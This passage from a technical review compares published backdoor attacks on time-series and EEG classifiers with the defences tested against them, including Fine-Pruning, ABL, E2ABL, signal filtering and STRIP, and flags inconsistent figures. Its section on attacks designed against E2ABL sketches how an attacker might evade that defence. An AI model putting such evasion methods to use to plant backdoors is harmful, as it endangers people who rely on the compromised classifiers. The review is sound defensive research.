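| Synthetic | 82.4% → 78.3% | 99.5% → 61.5% | 81.1% → 77.6% | 99.8% → 92.3% |
| Climate | 93.5% → 86.2% | 100.0% → 60.0% | 94.8% → 85.2% | 100.0% → 70.2% |
| Stock | 36.8% → 37.2% | 89.6% → 65.2% | 37.5% → 38.0% | 100.0% → 84.8% |
| Epilepsy | 80.4% → 64.7% | 92.9% → 37.6% | 94.2% → 78.9% | 99.5% → 66.7% |
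| RacketSports | 78.0% → 60.3% | 95.1% → 54.2% | 86.2% → 72.1% | 99.6% → 91.6% |
| UWave | 73.6% → 55.5% | 99.0% → 55.4% | 77.5% → 51.1% | 97.1% → 59.0% |
| Eye | 89.3% → 82.5% | 90.3% → 36.8% | 96.0% → 88.5% | 98.7% → 94.8% |

TSBA's ASR fell by 24 to 55 points in Huang and colleagues' tests. In Jiang and colleagues' tests of supplied models, Fine-Pruning never lowered it by more than 4.3 points. On UWave, which both papers used, TSBA kept an ASR of 94.3% in Jiang and colleagues' test and 55.4% in Huang and colleagues'. *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (2024), which proposes a defence, also reports a pruning result that conflicts with Jiang and colleagues'.

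The attack success rates measured after the defence overstate what remains of the backdoor, because they include ordinary errors that happen to give the target label. On Stock, which has three classes, the pruned TSBA models had a clean accuracy of 37.2%. If their errors fall evenly on the two wrong classes, they give the target label to about 31% of the other series without any trigger, which is nearly half of the remaining attack success rate of 65.2%. Ordinary errors could account for 17.5 of the remaining 36.8 points on Eye, which has two classes, but only about six points on UWave.

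The two papers' setups differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Huang and colleagues poisoned half of the training data, while Jiang and colleagues poisoned a tenth, and Min and colleagues found in tests on images that fine-tuning works better against heavier poisoning. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned on what appears to be the whole clean training set, which a victim who receives a finished model wouldn't have. Their pruning damaged the networks far more, lowering CA by about 18 points on UWave, compared with 3.6 in Jiang and colleagues' test. Neither paper varies these factors one at a time, so the cause remains unknown. The comparison does show that TSBA doesn't resist Fine-Pruning under all conditions.

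FreqBack did better than TSBA. Its average ASR over the seven datasets rose from 76.4% after pruning alone to 79.9% after fine-tuning, while TSBA's fell by 20 points to 53.0%. FreqBack's triggers may use features that the network needs for clean series, in which case training on clean data would restore the trigger's effect along with the accuracy.

With random target labels, FreqBack appears to stand out less. The table compares its average results on the same seven datasets with those of the fixed noise segment and of triggers generated by projected gradient descent (PGD).

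| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after Fine-Pruning | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise segment | 68.2% | 40.5% | 27.7 |
| PGD | 82.9% | 56.8% | 26.1 |
| FreqBack | 95.3% | 71.1% | 24.2 |

All three attacks lost about the same number of points. FreqBack ended highest mainly because it started highest, so this test gives little reason to think that its triggers are harder to prune away than a fixed trigger. The result also contradicts Jiang and colleagues' tests, where Fine-Pruning made short fixed patterns almost completely ineffective.

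### Feature Shift Tuning with seven series

Huang and colleagues ran FST, which retrains the whole network with a new last layer, for 40 epochs on 2% of the clean data. They show the remaining attack success rate (ASR) and the loss of accuracy only in a chart, averaged over the networks. They conclude that the attack resists FST because the model either keeps a high ASR or loses much of its accuracy.

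Two per cent is a reasonable share of a large image dataset. For CIFAR-10, it would be 1,000 pictures. If Huang and colleagues took 2% of their own training sets, they had the following to work with:

| Dataset | Training series | 2% of them | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy | 220 | 4 | 4 |
| RacketSports | 242 | 5 | 4 |
| Climate | 320 | 6 | 3 |
| Stock | 320 | 6 | 3 |
| Eye | 320 | 6 | 2 |
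| UWave | 352 | 7 | 8 |
| Synthetic | 1,200 | 24 | 3 |
| ElectricDevices | 8,926 | 179 | 7 |

On UWave, at least one class had no examples, so a new last layer couldn't learn to recognise it. On Epilepsy, a perfectly balanced draw gives only one series per class. With so little data, any model is likely to lose a lot of accuracy, whether or not it has a backdoor. Only ElectricDevices, and perhaps Synthetic, gave FST enough data for its failure to be strong evidence about FreqBack. Min and colleagues' smallest successful image test used 50 images.

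The defences are also hard to compare with one another because they were given different amounts of clean data. FST received 2% of it, while Fine-Pruning apparently received all of it, so a difference between their results could come from the method or from the data.

### Settings and defences the attack designers did not try

In both papers, the authors used one setting per defence for every dataset. The results can show that a defender who downloads a defence and runs it unchanged may remain exposed, which is a useful warning because a real defender can't measure ASR while adjusting the settings. They don't show that a tuned version of the same defence would fail.

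The difference is clearest for Fine-Pruning, which was originally designed to stop pruning once CA drops by a chosen amount, such as four points. In Jiang and colleagues' tests of supplied TSBA models, CA fell by less than four points on 12 of the 13 datasets even after fine-tuning, so a defender could probably have pruned further. Liu and colleagues had to prune well over half of a layer before their own backdoors failed. In Huang and colleagues' tests of TSBA, CA fell by more than four points on six of seven datasets, so pruning the same 30% was often too much. A fair test would raise the pruning rate step by step and report ASR at the point where a defender watching only CA would stop.

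ANP also needs tuning. Wu and Wang suggest tuning it on a known backdoor, and Jiang and colleagues could have used any of three, their fixed patterns and the hum. This might not have helped, since the single setting they used already removed all three but left TSBA with an ASR of 92.3%. But the best settings for a fixed pattern and a generated trigger may differ, and a defender could instead tune ANP on a public generator attack.

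*SoK* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, recommends giving every defence the same tuning effort, repeating each experiment and reporting standard deviations, and running each defence on models without a backdoor. It accepts default settings for comparing several defences, but the attack papers instead use them to argue that their attacks are hard to stop. Neither attack paper gives standard deviations for its defence results or runs the defences on models without a backdoor.

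The two papers leave most kinds of defence untested. Jiang and colleagues describe a victim in the poisoned-data setting who inspects the training set and removes suspicious series, but they do not test this defence. They could have tested activation clustering and spectral signatures using only the poisoned datasets they had already made. Neither paper tests STRIP or any other defence that checks incoming series at prediction time.

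Jiang and colleagues also left Neural Attention Distillation and Anti-Backdoor Learning out of their tests, although they cite both and one of the team, Xingjun Ma, helped to design both. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no work on backdoor defences for time-series classifiers, although *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* had appeared the year before.

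## Defences built for time-series classifiers and their designers' tests

The attack designers tested only defences that act on a finished model. A victim who trains on possibly poisoned data can also act during training, and *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* tests two such defences against TSBA. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) and its successor, E2ABL, lowered TSBA's attack success rate from more than 94% to between 9% and 24%. All four designers of TSBA worked on E2ABL with Yige Li, the first author of the ABL paper.

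### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, measured how quickly a network learns poisoned examples. They poisoned a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images with each of nine attacks and tracked the training loss of clean and poisoned images separately. The loss on poisoned images fell faster for all nine attacks, and for six of them it was almost zero after two epochs. One of the six was Dynamic, the sample-specific attack that Wu and Wang call IAB. Attacks with a higher ASR were also learned faster.

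Their explanation is that a trigger gives the network a simple rule for predicting one label, whereas every ordinary class contains some difficult examples. They argue that an attacker can't easily avoid this weakness, because a trigger that the network learned slowly would work less often or need more poisoned data.

Deleting the examples with the lowest loss is not enough. Some triggered examples keep a high loss, and Dynamic can succeed with only 50 or 100 of them. Later in training, many clean examples have a low loss too. ABL therefore works in three steps:

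1. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, train on all the data with the loss sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, where ℓ is the ordinary loss of an example and γ is 0.5. Training lowers ℓ while it is above γ and raises it again once it falls below.
2. Set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. Clean examples tend to stay near γ, so most of the examples well below it should be triggered ones.
3. For the remaining 80 epochs, minimise the average loss on the other 99% minus the average loss on the isolated 1%. The subtraction makes the network unlearn the link between trigger and target.

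A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the labelled class a probability of e^(−0.5), or about 61%. A network that gives every class the same probability starts at a loss of 2.3 with ten classes but only 0.69 with two. The ten-class loss has far enough to fall that examples the network learns quickly can separate from those it learns slowly. On the many two-class time-series datasets, clean series would reach the limit almost at once, and the default γ might separate them poorly from triggered ones.

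Isolating 1% of the data is enough when 10% of it carries triggers because both terms in the third step are averages. If all the isolated examples are triggered, nine of every 99 remaining examples still reinforce the backdoor. Those nine have a total weight of 9/99, or 0.09, while the isolated examples have a weight of 1 in the opposite direction. If the gradients are about the same size, the unlearning effect is eleven times as strong. The ratio falls to about two to one when half of the data carries triggers, and to 1.4 to one at 70%.

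The results fit this estimate. ABL lowered Dynamic's ASR on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 25.7% at a poison rate of 50%, but left it at 69.4% at a rate of 70%. The ASR of BadNets, which uses a fixed patch, was about 5% after ABL at both rates.

The argument also holds only if unlearning some triggers weakens the others. This is automatic with a fixed pattern, but sample-specific triggers must share a feature in the network for it to happen. ABL's results on the Dynamic attack suggest that they often do. At the usual 10% poison rate, Dynamic's ASR fell from 100% to 18.5% on CIFAR-10 and to 6.2% on German traffic signs. The fixed Blend trigger ended at 16.2% and 24.6%, so varying the trigger by image gave no consistent advantage.

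### The second head of E2ABL

E2ABL also relies on backdoors being learned quickly, but it uses a small extra classifier to detect this. If a backdoor is an easy task, the first few layers of a network should be able to learn it. The defender therefore attaches the extra classifier, made of two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, as a second head after the second block of a 34-layer residual network (ResNet-34). This increases the number of parameters by about a fifth and the running time by about a quarter.

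Training takes 60 epochs:

1. For two epochs, train the second head on all the data with the labels as given.
2. After every later epoch, score each series by how fast its loss has fallen in the second head. The 20% with the steepest falls form the suspect set.
3. Within the suspect set, take the series that make up the steepest 1% of all the data. Treat the label that the second head predicts most often for them as the attacker's target, then relabel each of these series with the main head's most probable other class.
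4. Train the main head on the unsuspected 80% and the relabelled 1%. Train the second head on the suspect set with its original labels, so that it keeps learning the trigger.

At the end, the defender discards the second head and keeps the main one. The score for a series with losses L₁, L₂, …, L_n over n epochs is

Δℓ = Σ from i = 2 to n of (L_i − L_{i−1}) / (i − 1)²

The most negative scores are the most suspicious. Take a series whose loss falls from 2.0 to 0.5 and then to 0.3:

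Δℓ = (0.5 − 2.0)/1 + (0.3 − 0.5)/4 = −1.5 − 0.05 = −1.55

For a series with losses of 2.0, 1.6 and 1.2, the score is

Δℓ = (1.6 − 2.0)/1 + (1.2 − 1.6)/4 = −0.4 − 0.1 = −0.5

E2ABL ranks the first series as more suspicious. The denominators grow quickly, so the score depends mostly on the change from the first epoch to the second. A series with losses of 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 0.1 scores only −0.21, despite its steep fall in the fourth epoch. A trigger that the network learns within the first epoch could also escape detection, because recorded losses of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 give a score of −0.05. ABL would catch this trigger because it ranks examples by how low their loss is.

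If a training set has 1,000 series and 100 carry triggers, at least half of the 200 series in the suspect set are clean. The main head trains on the other 800 and ten relabelled series. If the attacker had poisoned half of the data, as Huang and colleagues did in their FreqBack tests, at least 300 of those 800 would carry triggers, and E2ABL would probably fail. On KickvsPunch, 1% of the training data is less than one series, so there would be nothing to relabel.

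The printed algorithm relabels the whole suspect set, but the text and the experiments describe relabelling only the top 1%.

The E2ABL paper compares this relabelling with alternatives against nine image attacks on CIFAR-10. Unlearning the top 1% instead, as ABL does, raised ASR by an average of one point and lowered clean accuracy (CA) by 3.5 points. Leaving those images out of the main head's training raised ASR by 8.1 points. For the Dynamic attack, the main head recovered the true label 88.6% of the time, and relabelling 5% of the data instead of 1% would have lowered ASR from 12.2% to about 5%. The paper reports no such experiment for time series, although a further reduction in ASR would matter most for TSBA.

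The defence separated clean and triggered images well but not perfectly. For Dynamic, the suspect set contained 94.4% of the triggered images at the tenth epoch, so about 280 of the 5,000 triggered images in CIFAR-10's 50,000-image training set still reached the main head with the attacker's label. The paper also gives the purity of the unsuspected set as 98.4%, which would mean about 640 did. Dynamic's final ASR was only 12.2%, which is hard to reconcile with either number given the paper's statement that fewer than five such images noticeably raise ASR.

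### TSBA against four defences

The time-series tests used ResNet-34, a poison rate of 10% and three datasets. The defences tested included ABL, E2ABL, Fine-Pruning and Neural Attention Distillation. Neural Attention Distillation received 5% of the data as clean examples, while ABL and E2ABL need no clean data. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) and then the clean accuracy (CA) for TSBA in the poisoned-data setting.

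| Dataset, as labelled | No defence | Fine-Pruning | Distillation | ABL | E2ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicDigits | 97.7% / 83.5% | 63.2% / 62.2% | 57.6% / 71.3% | 24.1% / 79.2% | 16.9% / 81.5% |
| ECG5000 | 98.7% / 98.1% | 58.7% / 63.5% | 45.2% / 74.6% | 10.8% / 91.7% | 8.6% / 94.8% |
| UWave | 94.1% / 89.7% | 54.7% / 73.7% | 48.5% / 77.1% | 15.3% / 84.8% | 14.6% / 89.3% |

Fine-Pruning and distillation cut TSBA's ASR by about half and seriously damaged the classifier. ABL alone achieved most of the reduction in ASR. The second head lowered ASR by a further 3.4 points on average, and by less than one point on UWave. It was more useful for accuracy, raising CA by 3.3 points over ABL.

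On unpoisoned datasets, E2ABL's CA was also within 0.2 points of that from ordinary training, while ABL lost between 1.3 and 2.3 points. This is a considerable advantage because a defender rarely knows whether a dataset is poisoned.

The next table compares TSBA with other attacks in the same paper. The rows for TSBA and TimeTrojan show averages over the three time-series datasets. TimeTrojan has two versions, one that searches for triggers by differential evolution and one that takes a single gradient step. CBA is a fixed-target image attack that combines features of ordinary classes.

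| Attack | Data | No defence | Fine-Pruning | Distillation | ABL | E2ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSBA | Time series | 96.8% | 58.9% | 50.4% | 16.8% | 13.4% |
| TimeTrojan, evolution | Time series | 97.0% | 33.5% | 18.8% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| TimeTrojan, gradient | Time series | 82.2% | 18.5% | 7.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Dynamic | CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 87.6% | 31.6% | 18.8% | 12.2% |
| Dynamic | Traffic signs | 100.0% | 99.8% | 69.6% | 6.5% | 5.7% |
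| Blend (fixed) | Traffic signs | 100.0% | 99.2% | 7.5% | 25.8% | 12.2% |
| CBA | CIFAR-10 | 89.1% | 75.9% | 34.9% | 29.3% | 25.6% |

TSBA survived every defence better than TimeTrojan did, although TimeTrojan's evolutionary version started with the same attack success rate. Both attacks compute a separate trigger for each series, so that can't explain the difference. TimeTrojan may have done worse because it is a cruder attack. Before any defence was applied, its evolutionary version had already lowered clean accuracy by 13 to 17 points, whereas TSBA had lowered it by less than three.

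Against E2ABL, TSBA did about as well as Dynamic did on CIFAR-10. CBA, whose triggers consist of features that the network needs anyway, survived best. TSBA's training may push its generator towards such features too.

Some of the lowest ASRs suggest that the network still detects the trigger and has learned to avoid the target class when the trigger is present. After ABL, the gradient version of TimeTrojan had an ASR of 0.04% on ArabicDigits, where the network misclassified 16.4% of clean series. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 1.8% of series would receive the target label without any trigger, far more than 0.04%.

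### Do TSBA's triggers fool a clean network?

These results suggest that most of TSBA's effect in the poisoned-data setting comes from a backdoor that the victim's network learns during training, rather than from triggers acting as adversarial perturbations. If the triggers worked mainly as adversarial perturbations, most of them should still succeed against a network trained with E2ABL. But ASR fell to between 9% and 17%, and ordinary errors account for only one or two points of that.

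The evidence is indirect, because the main head also trains on a few triggered series with corrected labels, which could make it more resistant to the triggers. Testing a network trained only on the original clean data would be more direct. The result also provides little evidence about the supplied-model setting, where the attacker trains the generator and the final classifier together.

The earlier claim that TSBA resists defences needs qualifying, because Jiang and colleagues did not include ABL in their poisoned-data tests. If they had, they would probably have found that it stopped their attack in most cases.

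### Checking the figures against the TSBA paper

Both papers tested TSBA on residual networks at a 10% poison rate, so their results before any defence should be similar. They aren't:

| Dataset | CA without attack, TSBA tests | CA without attack, E2ABL tests | ASR, TSBA tests | ASR, E2ABL tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicDigits | 99.6% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 97.7% |
| ECG | 86.2% | 99.6% | 83.7% | 98.7% |
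| UWave | 92.2% | 92.5% | 76.7% | 94.1% |

The accuracies for ArabicDigits and ECG appear to be swapped. This is an inference from the numbers, as neither paper mentions an error, but the match to the first decimal place is unlikely to be chance. The accuracies under attack follow the same pattern, so the labels on the two full blocks of results are probably swapped. If so, E2ABL's best result (8.6%) is on ArabicDigits and its worst (16.9%) is on ECG. The averages over the three datasets do not change.

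The E2ABL paper also calls its heart dataset ECG5000 and says all three datasets come from the MTS archive. But ECG5000 belongs to the UCR archive, and the MTS archive has a different dataset called ECG. The residual network in the TSBA tests was 93.9% accurate on ECG5000, which matches neither figure.

The attack success rates are 14 to 20 points higher than the earlier ones if the blocks are swapped back, and 15 to 19 points higher if they aren't, so an exchange of labels doesn't explain the increase. The higher rates look more like the TSBA paper's results for supplied models, which were between 98.2% and 100% on these datasets. The networks may differ in depth, or the E2ABL team may have used stronger generators.

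The difference could favour the defences. Li and colleagues found that networks learn stronger attacks faster, which makes the poisoned examples easier to isolate. A version of TSBA that reached only 80% without a defence might leave more of its triggered series in the unsuspected set. The E2ABL paper reports one poison rate, one network and no standard deviations for its time-series tests, so it doesn't show the size of this effect.

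### Why the Fine-Pruning tests disagree

Fine-Pruning lowered the attack success rate of poisoned-data attacks on ArabicDigits, ECG and UWave by 3.4 to 4.7 points in the TSBA paper and by 34 to 40 points in the E2ABL paper. The later paper doesn't discuss the difference, although four researchers worked on both.

The two tests used different stopping rules. Jiang and colleagues always removed 30% of the neurons. The E2ABL team pruned the last convolutional layer until CA fell below the lowest CA of any undefended model. That rule allows far more pruning, because TimeTrojan had already damaged some of the undefended models. The results for TSBA on UWave, which Huang and colleagues also used, show how closely the damage to the backdoor follows the damage to the classifier:

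| Test | Setting | CA lost, in points | ASR before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSBA paper | Supplied model | 3.6 | 98.0% → 94.3% |
| TSBA paper | Poisoned data | 4.4 | 72.5% → 68.3% |
| FreqBack paper | Supplied model | 18.1 | 99.0% → 55.4% |
| E2ABL paper | Poisoned data | 16.0 | 94.1% → 54.7% |

TSBA fell to about 55% in both tests where the network lost 16 to 18 points of accuracy, but hardly changed in the two where the network lost about four. Liu and colleagues also needed heavy pruning to remove their backdoors. The difference in lost accuracy is therefore the most likely explanation for the conflicting results, though the networks and the strength of the attack also differ.

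The pruning results don't seem to fit the stopping rule. On the dataset labelled ECG5000, the lowest CA of an undefended model was 86.4%, yet pruning ended at 63.5%. If the E2ABL team had removed channels one at a time, they should have stopped much nearer the limit. For an unattacked model on ArabicDigits, pruning ended at 82.2%, well above the limit of 69.1%. The team may have removed channels in large steps or used a different rule for some models.

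Neither test produced a usable repair. The first left both the classifier and the backdoor intact, and the second weakened the backdoor but reduced accuracy by between 16 and 35 points. A curve of attack success rate against clean accuracy for the same models would settle whether a usable repair is possible, but neither paper provides one.

### TrojanTime's attack

In June 2025, Dong and colleagues presented a defence alongside TrojanTime, an attack designed for attackers who lack the training data, at the data-mining conference PAKDD. The attacker uses unrelated series in place of the missing data and first alters them with projected gradient descent.

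The attacker then adds the trigger T to a copy of every altered series x and continues training to minimise

mean squared error between f′(x) and f(x) + λ · loss(f′(T(x)), target)

Here f is the original model, f′ is the modified one, and λ is 1. The first term compares the two models' raw scores, so that f′ keeps behaving like f on series without a trigger. The attacker also freezes the model's batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals using averages recorded during the original training. Otherwise these layers would adapt to the unrelated data.

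Dong and colleagues removed each part of the attack in turn, using a fixed trigger on ECG5000. Without the freezing, ASR against InceptionTime fell from 100% to 19.6%. Without the comparison of raw scores, the CA of another network, LSTMFCN, fell from 93.6% to 61.4%. However, individual results vary a lot. The full attack on LSTMFCN reached an ASR of 99.9% in this experiment but 72.1% in the main one, with the same dataset and type of trigger.

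### TrojanTime's defence

The defence looks for strong activity in the last layers of the finished model. Dong and colleagues noticed that successful backdoors made triggered series produce larger outputs there than clean ones. The defender runs the available series through the model, measures the size (norm) of the late layers' outputs and isolates the top 5%. Over 20 epochs, the defender then minimises

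loss on the remaining series − α · loss on the isolated series

The weight α starts at 10 and falls steadily to 1. The unlearning is much like ABL's, but the defence selects series by their activity rather than by how fast the network learned them.

The defence works only if a trigger produces unusually strong activations. In the earlier example of a four-channel heartbeat classifier, a trigger with its own channel gave the activations (1, 4, 6, 0), which have a norm of √53, or 7.3. Clean beats had a norm of √17, or 4.1, so the defence would isolate the triggered beat first. The trigger that shared channels with the clean task gave (3, 2, 0, 0), which has a norm of 3.6, so the defence would isolate clean beats and leave the triggered one in the data it treats as clean.

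Dong and colleagues tested only three triggers: a fixed pattern, a random pattern and an imitation of mains hum. None of these comes from a generator. The table gives averages over the three triggers and two networks.

| Dataset | CA before → after | ASR before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ECG5000 | 93.6% → 93.1% | 74.9% → 15.1% |
| TwoPatterns | 86.1% → 93.6% | 48.6% → 2.5% |
| Coffee | 83.9% → 54.2% | 76.9% → 29.5% |
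| BirdChicken | 70.8% → 70.0% | 93.3% → 53.3% |

On ECG5000, the defence reduced the ASRs of fixed and random patterns in InceptionTime from almost 100% to 18.9% and 17.0%, respectively, with little loss of accuracy. The hum's ASR fell only from 74.6% to 41.5%. The hum is the most relevant of the three triggers because it covers the whole series smoothly, as TSBA's triggers do.

Some of the averages include attacks that had failed before the defence was applied. In LSTMFCN, the hum's ASR was only 4.8% on ECG5000 and 0% on Coffee, so there was no backdoor to remove. In two cases, both in InceptionTime, the defence raised the hum's ASR, from 60% to 90% on BirdChicken and from 2.1% to 9.6% on TwoPatterns.

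The low ASRs on Coffee are partly misleading. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 28 series, 13 of them outside the target class. A model that never predicted the target class would have a CA of 13/28, or 46.4%, and an ASR of 0%. Two of the three repaired LSTMFCN models have exactly these scores, though their CA was 100% before repair. Dong and colleagues attribute some failures to training sets of about 20 series, in which the top 5% is a single series.

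Dong and colleagues compare the repaired models only with the attacked ones, not with models given ordinary fine-tuning. The 7.5-point rise in CA on TwoPatterns may come mainly from the additional training on real data after an attack that used unrelated series.

The defence also needs triggered series to isolate. Dong and colleagues chose to isolate 5% of the data because that worked when 10% of it carried triggers. In their threat model, however, the attacker tampers with a stored model and never touches the victim's data, so the victim would isolate 5% of a clean dataset and teach the model to misclassify it. The method suits a victim who still holds the poisoned training data or who has recorded signals during an attack.

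### Attacks designed against E2ABL

Few other defences for time-series classifiers in general seem to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *TimeGuard*, the main new defence for time series, is for forecasting models, and ABL was ineffective on those models in its tests. No published attack seems to have been trained to defeat E2ABL. *BadTime* lists seven attacks on time-series classifiers, including TSBA and TimeTrojan, which are older than E2ABL. Two others, FreqBack and TrojanTime, date from 2025, but neither was designed with E2ABL in mind.

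An attacker who knew about E2ABL could poison more than 20% of the data, although that would be easier to notice. They could also use several target classes, because E2ABL looks for one target label when it corrects the most suspicious series. Another option would be to make triggers for many series, train a test network on them and insert only the triggers that the network learns slowly. An extra loss term could also train TSBA's generator to favour such triggers directly.

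The image tests suggest that an attacker could not evade ABL just by making the network learn triggered examples slightly more slowly. Two of the attacks in the ABL paper, which change the network's internal features, partly slowed the fall in loss, but ABL still lowered their ASRs on CIFAR-10 from 88.5% and 99.1% to less than 0.1%. An attacker would probably have to make triggered series as hard to learn as clean ones, which would weaken the backdoor or require more poisoned data.

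An attacker who supplies the finished model doesn't face this problem, because the victim never runs the training. In that case, Li and colleagues suggest reconstructing the trigger with Neural Cleanse, then unlearning it. In Jiang and colleagues' tests of supplied models, a similar combination barely affected TSBA.

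## Tests on brain, heart, movement and speech signals

The tests on the general archives did not include filtering the signal before classification or checking each input at prediction time, two defences that suit signals well. Researchers have tried both on brain recordings, and have also tried prediction-time checks on speech. Most of their triggers were fixed, so the results are only indirect evidence about generated triggers.

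### What signal processing does to a trigger

Before a sensor signal reaches the classifier, developers usually filter out frequencies they don't need, reduce the number of samples per second and rescale the values. If an attacker adds the trigger before these steps, the steps change it too.

Ordinary band-pass and notch filters are linear, which means that a filter F acts on the signal and the trigger separately:

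F(x + g(x)) = F(x) + F(g(x))

A small trigger is no easier to filter out than a large one with the same frequencies, because a low-pass filter removes the same fraction of both. If a trigger averages 2.1% of the signal's amplitude, as TSBA's do, and three quarters of its energy lies above the filter's cut-off, a quarter of the energy gets through. Amplitude scales with the square root of energy, so the remaining trigger has half its original amplitude (√0.25 = 0.5), or about 1% of the signal's.

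Some simple triggers would not survive a standard pipeline. Heart monitors often have a notch filter to remove mains hum, which would also remove a trigger that imitates the hum at the same frequency. It is harder to predict whether generated triggers would survive. When the target is a recurrent network, a low-pass filter would weaken TSBA's triggers but let FreqBack's lower frequencies pass. An attacker who knows the filter F can also include it when training the generator g, by minimising −log f_t(F(x + clip(g(x)))).

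A signal down-sampled from 256 to 128 samples per second can represent only frequencies up to 64 Hz. Software normally removes higher frequencies before down-sampling. If it doesn't, a trigger at 100 Hz appears at 28 Hz, because the two waves have identical values at 128 samples per second.

Standardising each series separately, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, erases any trigger that only shifts or scales the whole series. A generated trigger changes the shape of the series, and at 2% of the amplitude it barely affects the mean or standard deviation, so it would pass almost intact. Standardising a whole dataset with the same two constants scales signal and trigger equally, so it removes neither kind of trigger.

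Recordings with several channels allow other triggers and other filters. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and a brain-computer interface classifies the recording. *Active Poisoning* (2024) describes an attack that adds a train of short pulses to all channels at once, starting at a random point in each recording. Many EEG pipelines subtract the average of all electrodes from each one. For a channel x_c, a channel average x̄ and a pulse p, this gives

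(x_c + p) − (x̄ + p) = x_c − x̄

and the trigger disappears. A generator that makes a different change for each channel would lose only the part that the channels share.

*Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a trigger that filtering over time can't remove. The trigger is a matrix W that mixes the channels. If the pipeline applies the same linear filter F to every channel, then F(Wx) = W·F(x), so the filtered recording still has the same mixing.

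Simple triggers also work on heart recordings. Another review called *SoK*, a 2024 paper on healthcare AI, describes a fixed cosine wave covering 2% of a single-lead electrocardiogram. With 5% of the training data poisoned, this trigger made a convolutional network report atrial fibrillation in 97.67% of cases, but with 1% poisoned it never worked. A short cosine has most of its energy near one frequency, so a filter could remove it only if the diagnosis doesn't need that frequency.

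### Filtering brain recordings

Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Professor X*, tested filtering and down-sampling against a backdoor in EEG classifiers. Their attacker only supplies poisoned data, and prepares it in three steps:

1. Choose one real EEG recording from each class as the trigger for that class.
2. Use reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error search guided by a reward, to choose half of the electrodes and a tenth of the frequencies.
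3. At those electrodes and frequencies, move the amplitude of other recordings from the same class most of the way towards the trigger's, using A′ = 0.2·A + 0.8·A_trigger, and leave the phase (the timing of each wave) unchanged.

The poisoned recordings keep their true labels, so a victim who checks labels finds nothing wrong. At prediction time, the attacker applies the trigger of whichever class they want. The change differs between recordings but pushes them all towards the same spectrum, so the trigger is closer to a fixed one than to a generated one.

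One term in the reward spreads out the chosen frequencies, and another favours high frequencies because people notice them less. Liu, Song and colleagues ran the attack with and without the spreading term. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for EEGNet, a small convolutional network, after the victim processed both the training and the test data. ASR counts recordings already in the target class, so a model without a backdoor would score 33.3% on emotions and 25% on the other tasks.

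| Task | Frequencies spread out | No processing | Below 20 Hz removed | Above 30 Hz removed | 25% down-sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | Yes | 85.7% | 82.9% | 89.2% | 90.8% |
| Emotions | No | 85.9% | 81.6% | 33.3% | 80.7% |
| Imagined movements | Yes | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Imagined movements | No | 100.0% | 100.0% | 25.0% | 99.0% |
| Epilepsy | Yes | 94.4% | 91.4% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
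| Epilepsy | No | 25.0% | 86.4% | 25.0% | 24.9% |

In the tests on emotions and imagined movements, removing everything above 30 Hz completely stopped the trigger that was not spread across frequencies, but did little or nothing against the one that was spread out. Filtering works if the whole trigger lies in the discarded band, but an attacker can avoid this by spreading the trigger, without knowing which filter the victim uses. Filtering also lowered clean accuracy (CA) on emotions from 53.5% to 46.3%.

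The victim trained on filtered data, so the network could learn whatever the filter left of the trigger. Filtering only at prediction time might weaken the backdoor more, because the trigger would then differ from the one in the training data. Clean recordings would also differ from those used in training.

The epilepsy results are less reliable. Without the spreading term, the backdoor failed on unprocessed data but succeeded in 86.4% of cases after filtering, which is hard to explain. The paper also gives identical results for EEGNet at poison rates of 10% and 40%. One of the two labels is probably wrong, because the paper reports elsewhere that ASR rises with the poison rate.

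The classifiers were weak. On imagined movements, which have four classes, the unattacked EEGNet had a CA of only 32.7%, yet the triggers worked every time. The triggers were evidently much easier for the network to recognise than the brain activity. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) is designed to detect this difference, so it would be a natural defence to try.

Liu, Song and colleagues also report that their attack gets past four general defences, but two of those defences were unlikely to stop it in these tests. Neural Cleanse looks for one class that is unusually easy to reach, and here every class had its own trigger. Fine-Pruning barely lowered ASR until it had removed about 70% of the neurons, but its designers also had to prune about that heavily in their own tests.

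Clean and triggered recordings had similar entropies under STRIP, and spectral signatures did not clearly separate 500 triggered recordings from 5,000 clean ones. The second result may be partly because the poisoned recordings had their true labels. A poisoned recording that belongs to its labelled class is less likely to stand out from that class than one of TSBA's relabelled series.

Liu, Song and colleagues excluded TSBA and TimeTrojan from their comparison because they "control the training of target model", but TSBA's poisoned-data version does not. One attack they did include marks the target class by compressing the amplitude of the whole recording. It reached an ASR of 86.5% against EEGNet on imagined movements. If the compression is uniform, standardising each recording separately would erase it.

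### STRIP on spoken digits

STRIP-ViTA, the version of STRIP in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, applies the blending test to sound and text as well as images. The sound tests used one-second recordings of the ten spoken digits and a fixed trigger that sounds like background noise. The attacker poisoned 1,000 of the 11,360 training recordings, or about 9%.

One network took the raw sound wave as input and had a CA of 86.6% and an ASR of 98.4%. The other took a spectrogram, an image of how the frequencies change over time, and had a CA of 96.6% and an ASR of 99.4%. Neither backdoor changed CA by more than 0.2 points. The defender made 100 blends per recording. The last two columns leave out recordings on which the trigger failed.

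| Clean recordings rejected | Triggered recordings missed, sound wave | Same, working triggers only | Spectrogram, working triggers only |
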